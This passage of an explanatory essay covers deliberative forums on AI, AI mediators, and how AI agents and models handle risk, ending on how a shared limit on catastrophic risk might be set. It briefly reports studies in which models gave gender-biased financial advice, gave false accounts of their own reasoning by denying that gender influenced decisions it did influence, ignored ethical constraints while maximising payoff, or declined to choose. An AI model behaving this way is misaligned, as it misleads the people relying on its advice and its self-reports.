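The people who came may also have been unusually open to AI. The polling company interviewed 16,344 people, of whom a third expressed interest and 9% took part. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Chang and colleagues weighted the sample to match each population on characteristics such as age and gender, but this weighting can't correct for a reluctance to spend a weekend at a technology company's forum. Southside distrusts the health service, so it would probably be underrepresented at an event the health service organised.

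### Forums in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held another forum, with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, supported agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A conditional objection like this is easier to act on than outright rejection. If Southside's residents would accept the symptom checker as long as a doctor confirmed its advice, the health service could offer them that safeguard.

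The lab's summary gives no before-and-after figures and no results by gender, race or worldview. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the same findings without naming any product or policy that changed. It says the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not release agents at all would have struggled to say so in answer to either question.

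*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, also from the Stanford lab, describes a deliberative poll held the month before on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. In the poll, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law, while control groups of 273 and 67 did not. The Colorado sample is too small to reveal much about differences between groups. If it had equal numbers of men and women, a gap between them would have to be about 27 points to be statistically significant. The lab mentions no change to the law in its description of the project.

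California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy, but the announcement includes no specific change that resulted and no comparison of priorities by gender or race. Since anyone could join, the participants may have been more worried about AI, or more interested in it, than other Californians.

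Other people want assemblies with more authority. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign aims to make community assemblies part of international AI governance. An independent assembly could consider whether to build a system as well as how it should behave, and people who distrust AI companies might be more willing to attend.

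### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's test of the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political or social question. The system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise them, and the system revises them.

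Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues found no such reduction when people read each other's opinions without a mediator. The main results measure division by how many people took each side of a question, not by gender, race or worldview. The study tested a method and did not set policy.

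Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements, but a vague statement can get high approval. Everyone in Northside and Southside could endorse "The health service should release the system once it is safe", because people in the two towns mean different things by "safe". Their disagreement would reappear as soon as somebody had to choose an acceptable number of missed illnesses. A better test of common ground would check whether people who endorse a statement also give the same answer about a particular case.

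### Groups that move to extremes

Cass Sunstein, who wanted experts to have more control over risk decisions, has also warned about *group polarisation*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) describe an example in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They recruited about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, in Colorado, and had small groups from each city discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

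The two standard explanations are that, in a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments people hear support that side, and that members who want the others' approval have a reason to shift the same way. Both would apply if the health service held one meeting in Northside and another in Southside.

Three features of Fishkin's polls should weaken these effects. Small groups contain people with different views, moderators and briefing materials introduce arguments that participants haven't made, and participants give their final opinions privately. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) compared each small group's opinions on each issue before and after discussion in 21 deliberative polls. It found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme.

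The strongest American evidence comes from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the environment and other issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy, compared with a control group, and disliked each other less. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information alone had pushed people with different worldviews apart. Talking to people on the other side may therefore matter more than the briefing materials, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

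Differences between political parties in their support for a policy are not direct evidence of how people with different worldviews judge risk. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) is more relevant. It examined how opinions changed across several deliberative polls and found that participants tended to move towards egalitarian and collectivist positions.

This makes narrowing gaps less clearly good news. Suppose support for the symptom checker fell from 80% to 30% in Northside and stayed at 20% in Southside. The gap would shrink from 60 points to 10, but only because people in Northside had changed their minds. They might have heard better arguments, or the format might have favoured Southside's way of thinking, and we couldn't tell which from the smaller gap. A hierarchical individualist who knew about Gastil's finding would have some reason to distrust the process.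 But discussion doesn't always make people more worried about technology. Participants in all four countries of the Meta forum became more positive about AI.

### Who does the talking

Bringing different people together doesn't guarantee that they all speak. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker had 94 groups of five people discuss how to redistribute income. They varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. When women were outnumbered and the group decided by majority, they spoke much less than their equal share. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, and when groups with many women decided by majority. One explanation is that a majority can ignore a lone dissenter unless the decision must be unanimous.

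Women are more worried than men about AI on average, so if they speak less in a discussion, it will leave out some arguments for caution that participants could have made. Somewhat reassuringly, Luskin and colleagues found that opinions did not regularly shift towards the views of more advantaged participants, such as men. But they measured opinions rather than speaking time, and a group could miss an important warning without anyone's opinion changing.

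Deliberative polls don't ask for a group verdict, which avoids one cause of the problem. Stanford's online platform manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have stayed silent. Organisers could also control who is in each group. If they randomly assign people to groups of ten from a population that is half women, about one group in six will have three women or fewer, and organisers can easily prevent this.

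The smaller a minority is, the harder it is to keep its members from being alone in a discussion group. If 12% of participants are Black, about two-thirds of randomly assigned groups of ten will have one Black member or none. Organisers could put several Black participants in some groups, but other groups would then have none. They could also let Black participants meet separately first, which would make it easier to raise concerns that a mixed group might pass over. But the more alike their views were, the more that meeting would resemble those in which Sunstein's groups moved to extremes. Sunstein recognises that such meetings can also develop arguments that people would otherwise never hear. A mixed discussion afterwards would let others test those arguments.

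### Facilitators that could steer opinion

An AI mediator that writes a group's conclusions has more influence than one that manages a queue. Suppose that nearly everyone in both towns would accept a trial of the symptom checker lasting anywhere from three months to a year. A mediator could favour Northside by always proposing three months, or Southside by always proposing a year, and participants would approve either way. High approval ratings are therefore not evidence that a mediator is neutral. Groups converged with the Habermas Machine but not when they only read each other's opinions. This is not entirely reassuring, because it suggests that the mediator's wording can change what people think.

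*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, recommends using AI to support the human side of deliberation, such as the relationships between participants.

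Fishkin's polls show that discussion can work without a mediator that drafts conclusions. Organisers who use one could give the same opinions to several mediators and check whether the resulting statements lean in different directions. They could also publish the drafts each mediator rejected, so that participants could see which compromises they were never offered.

### Disagreement that remains

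Even after a well-run deliberation, people usually still disagree. Suppose the health service runs a trial, both towns accept its estimate of missed illnesses, and a weekend of discussion clears up several misunderstandings. Support for release falls from 80% to 70% in Northside and rises from 20% to 40% in Southside. The remaining opponents understand the evidence, but they value seeing a doctor more than their neighbours do, or they live further from a hospital.

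| Decision rule | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority of all residents | 55% in favour | Release |
| Two-thirds majority of all residents | 55% in favour | Hold back |
| Majority in each town | 70% and 40% in favour | Hold back |
| Group-aware consensus of at least 0.723 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Hold back |

The discussion has moved the towns closer together but hasn't settled which of these rules to use. Residents could also deliberate about the rule, but Northside would have a reason to prefer a simple majority, while Southside would have a reason to prefer any of the others. The health service would do better to agree on a rule with both towns before anyone knows how the vote will turn out.

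## Risks people can choose for themselves and risks they share

The two towns need a common rule because the health service has to make one decision for everybody. Many other decisions can be made separately for each person. If an AI agent invests one woman's savings or books her flights, it can follow her own attitude to risk without combining her judgement with a neighbour's.

### Agents that follow one person's risk attitude

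*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two kinds of agent. A *proxy agent* learns its user's risk attitude and tries to act as she would. An *off-the-shelf tool* lets the user choose from several risk attitudes set by the developer.

Pension providers already offer such menus. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014.

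| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44% |

A user can choose from this table even if she doesn't know her own risk function. She can ask herself whether she could see her savings fall by 44% without selling everything.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think a proxy suits an agent that acts in its user's name, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings for her. It is less clear that a tool should copy its user's caution if she only wants a good result.

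A proxy has to find out its user's attitude to risk, and her choices between imaginary gambles don't show it reliably. In experiments by Holt and Laury, people were more cautious when they played for real money than when they only imagined it. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting by asking users how willing they are to take risks, from 0 to 10. In their travel example, the agent gets users to the airport six hours before an international flight if they answer 0 or 1, three hours before if they answer 4 to 6, and one hour before if they answer 9 or 10. The agent then adjusts to each user's feedback, but doesn't apply what it learns about her flights to her investments. This restriction makes sense because different measures of the same person's risk attitude agree poorly.

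The agent also has to know whether a user's caution applies to each bet or to a series of bets as a whole. A cautious user might refuse a single coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. But 100 such flips would gain her $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An agent that judged each flip separately would refuse them all, even though she might gladly accept the series.

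### The risk attitudes models already have

A model has some attitude to risk before anyone sets it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models either a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 to find where each model switched between the two. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as neutral on the researchers' scale. The researchers think newer models are more neutral because they more often just calculate the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to do this even when a scenario included legal or ethical constraints.

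A risk-neutral agent would take more risk than many users want. In Holt and Laury's experiments, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other recent models and responded more to context, while Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The sure amount at which Opus 5 switched its choice differed by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw the amounts together or one at a time. The paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four models that took this test, but the paper's figures show that its answers varied the most.

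All these gambles had even odds, so we can learn little from them about how a model would treat a tiny chance of disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min et al., 2026) used more realistic tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. To separate risk attitude from risk perception, the researchers had participants rate the danger from 0 to 100, then compared how cautiously they acted at the same rating. Five of the models kept nearly the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking was only weakly related to the other two rankings,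 so a buyer who had tested a model on investments couldn't be sure how cautiously it would fly a drone.

The six models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which they think pulls models towards an average. But a group of six will usually cover a narrower range than a group of 100, and *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024) found attitudes from risk-averse to risk-seeking among 30 older models.

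### Instructions and personas

Telling a model how much risk to accept works well on questionnaires. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older models a standard investor questionnaire. The models' average risk scores were 9 to 11 when the prompt described a risk-averse person, 18 to 22 for a neutral person, and 34 to 39 for a risk-seeking one.

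The same kind of instruction can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with risk attitude. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, however cautious she is, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Yet telling the models to be risk-averse increased their average underbid by about three-quarters, and telling them to be risk-seeking made Claude bid far too much. A user who asked for caution could therefore lose auctions she should have won.

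Users can also change a model's risk attitude without meaning to. In the study by Cho and colleagues, models that played a wealthier person gave bolder answers on a questionnaire. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite when GPT-4.1 played a gambling game, with an average risk score of 63 for the poor persona and 18 for the rich one. The questionnaire may explain part of the contradiction, because it counts investment knowledge and past investments as signs of risk tolerance, and wealthier people tend to have more of both. A user who mentions her low income can't predict whether the agent will become more or less careful with her money.

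The language of the prompt may matter too. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that two older models were more cautious than people surveyed in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. For the two Chinese cities, the models' predictions were further from people's answers when the prompt was in Chinese than in English.

The evidence on gender is mixed. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had a Qwen model gamble as "Joseph" and as "Kelly", and estimated the same risk attitude for both to two decimal places. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) ran tests that included assigning genders to models, and found that the models matched human risk behaviour only partly.

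Gender did affect the financial advice that a model gave. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice and gave the requests to GPT-5.2. They removed requests that mentioned the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the rest at random. The model recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less into diversified stock funds when the request was written by a woman and labelled "woman" than when it was written by a man and labelled "man". The label alone accounted for 0.54 points, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest.

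That gap is small in any one year, but in a simulation of whole working lives, people who followed the advice given to men had about 5% more wealth at 60 than people who followed the advice given to women. Racial labels made almost no difference, though Choukhmane and colleagues point out that a name or dialect might.

Models do not always give women more cautious advice than men. In one example from *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), a model told a man to save six months of expenses for emergencies and a woman to save at least three. To check whether gender influenced an answer, a developer has to swap the gender labels and compare the answers, because a model's own report is unreliable. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), several models changed their decisions when the researchers swapped the genders in a scenario, yet frequently reported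 that gender had no influence.

### Guessing a setting from demographics

A developer could also use gender deliberately. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss initially assuming that each user has the average attitude of their demographic group, then adjusting from there. They acknowledge the objection that this stereotypes people.

Having an agent give every woman a cautious setting and every man a bold one would also be inaccurate. If the right setting depends on which side of the overall midpoint a person falls, the agent would be wrong about 47% of people, given the gender gap that economists found using the Holt and Laury gambles. Even with the largest gap, from the Eckel and Grossman task, it would be wrong about 41%, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. As with raters, it is better to ask people than to infer their preferences from their gender.

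### Reckless settings and liability

Some users will ask for settings that would ruin them, such as one so extreme that the agent might put all their savings into lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who knowingly offers an unreasonable risk is reckless, and that one who never tests what a setting does is negligent. They give no general limit, because what is reasonable depends on the stakes and the setting's purpose. The case for a limit is weaker when a competent adult risks only her own money, since stopping her is paternalistic.

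If the savings disappear, someone has to be held responsible. The law on AI agents was unsettled when Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote, but they discuss a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

A risk setting could help a developer shift the blame to the user who chose it. A 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian shows how this can go wrong. Investigators named the test driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

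Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that asking a user to approve a plan at the last second doesn't make the plan her choice. A travel company that offers a "bold" agent should first tell her how often its users miss flights and how long they wait at airports. If she chooses the agent with that information, she can fairly share responsibility for a missed flight.

### When one user's setting endangers others

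Personal choice works best when only the user bears the consequences. A self-driving car that follows the preferences of a passenger who hates being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, which would reduce her risk of missing an appointment but endanger everyone on the road.

Other effects are less direct. If bold agents bid for most of the flats in a city, rents may rise, and a cautious tenant may have to accept a bold setting or lose the flat. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to a motorway where everybody else speeds, so a careful driver has to speed too. Similarly, if enough residents switch to the symptom checker, the health service may close the surgery and leave the others without a choice.

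Speed limits suggest a partial answer, which is to let people choose freely below a common maximum. People with different risk attitudes will still disagree about where to set that maximum.

### One limit for a hundred people

Some decisions can only have one limit that applies to everyone. If a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and the model causes a global catastrophe, people who never used it will suffer too, and they can't avoid the harm by choosing a safer setting for themselves.

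Suppose that 100 people have to agree on the highest yearly probability of catastrophe they will accept from such models. Forty would accept 1 in 100, and sixty would accept only 1 in 10,000. Three ordinary ways of averaging their answers give very different limits:

- The mean adds the answers and divides by 100: (0.4 × 1%) + (0.6 × 0.01%) = 0.41%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the answers and takes the hundredth root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude: 0.01^0.4 × 0.0001^0.6 = 0.00063, or 0.063%.
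- The median lines the answers up from lowest to highest and takes the middle one: 0.01%.

| Rule | Yearly limit | Roughly | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.41% | 1 in 250 | 18% |
| Geometric mean | 0.063% | 1 in 1,600 | 3% |
| Median | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The mean is about forty times the median, although both summarize the same people's views. If the best estimate of the yearly risk were 0.1%, the mean would allow the release and the other two rules would forbid it.

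Each rule has a weakness. The mean depends almost entirely on the forty bolder people. If they said 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the mean would rise to 4%, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The geometric mean would rise only to 0.16%, and the median wouldn't move. But the median gives no weight to the forty's estimates, and it would jump from 0.01% to 1% if 11 of the sixty cautious people joined them.

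No formula removes the conflict. Any limit above 0.01% exposes sixty people to more risk than they accept, and a limit of 0.01% may deny forty people benefits they think are worth the risk. More evidence can't show which number is correct, because a limit is a decision about how much risk to accept rather than a prediction. Like the towns' votes, the numbers don't show why people chose them.

Weighting and deliberation would change these limits differently. The middle column of numbers below shows the limits if each cautious person counts twice, on the assumption that they have twice as much to lose. The last column shows the limits if everyone counts equally but 20 people from each side settle on 1 in 1,000 after a discussion.

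| Rule | Everyone equal | Cautious people count double | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.41% | 0.26% | 0.24% |
| Geometric mean | 0.063% | 0.032% | 0.063% |
| Median | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Doubling the cautious group's weight lowers both means but not the median, which already falls within that group. If the bolder people had more to lose, for instance because they were ill and waiting for a cure, and each therefore counted for more than one and a half cautious people, the median would jump to 1%. In a catastrophe that would kill everyone, people are about equally exposed on the simplest measure, so weighting by exposure would change little.

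In this example, discussion reduces the ratio of the highest limit to the lowest from forty to about four. The choice of rule matters less when people's answers are closer together, but a real discussion might not bring them closer.

A limit on shared risk has to cover all the models together, so letting each company choose its own limit would not solve the problem either. If ten companies each ran an independent yearly risk of 0.1%, the total yearly risk would be about 1%, a hundred times what the sixty people accept.

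### Who sets the limits now

No body representing everyone at risk sets such a limit today. Several institutions make decisions that partly do the job.

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. This approach is closest to weighting, with nearly all the weight given to the company's staff and the experts they consult. It leaves out most of the people who would suffer if the company were wrong, and the people who decide have a financial interest in release. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how likely harm is, so a member of the public can't easily tell whether a company accepts a risk of something like 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

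The US government has an arrangement to access advanced models before release. This too resembles weighting, but it gives more weight to the judgement of officials and government specialists, who don't profit from the model. Access gives them information, but their judgement can limit developers only if they can also delay or stop a release. American voters influence these officials through elections. People in other countries have no say, though a catastrophe would affect them too.

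Local votes on data centres, which some American communities held in November 2026, are the clearest case of aggregation, because each voter counts equally. They also resemble weighting by exposure, since only people who live nearby can vote, and those people put up with the building and its demand for power and water. The votes leave out people elsewhere who might benefit from the models that run there or be harmed by them. They are also a poor way to limit the risk of a shared catastrophe, because a company that loses in one county can build in another.
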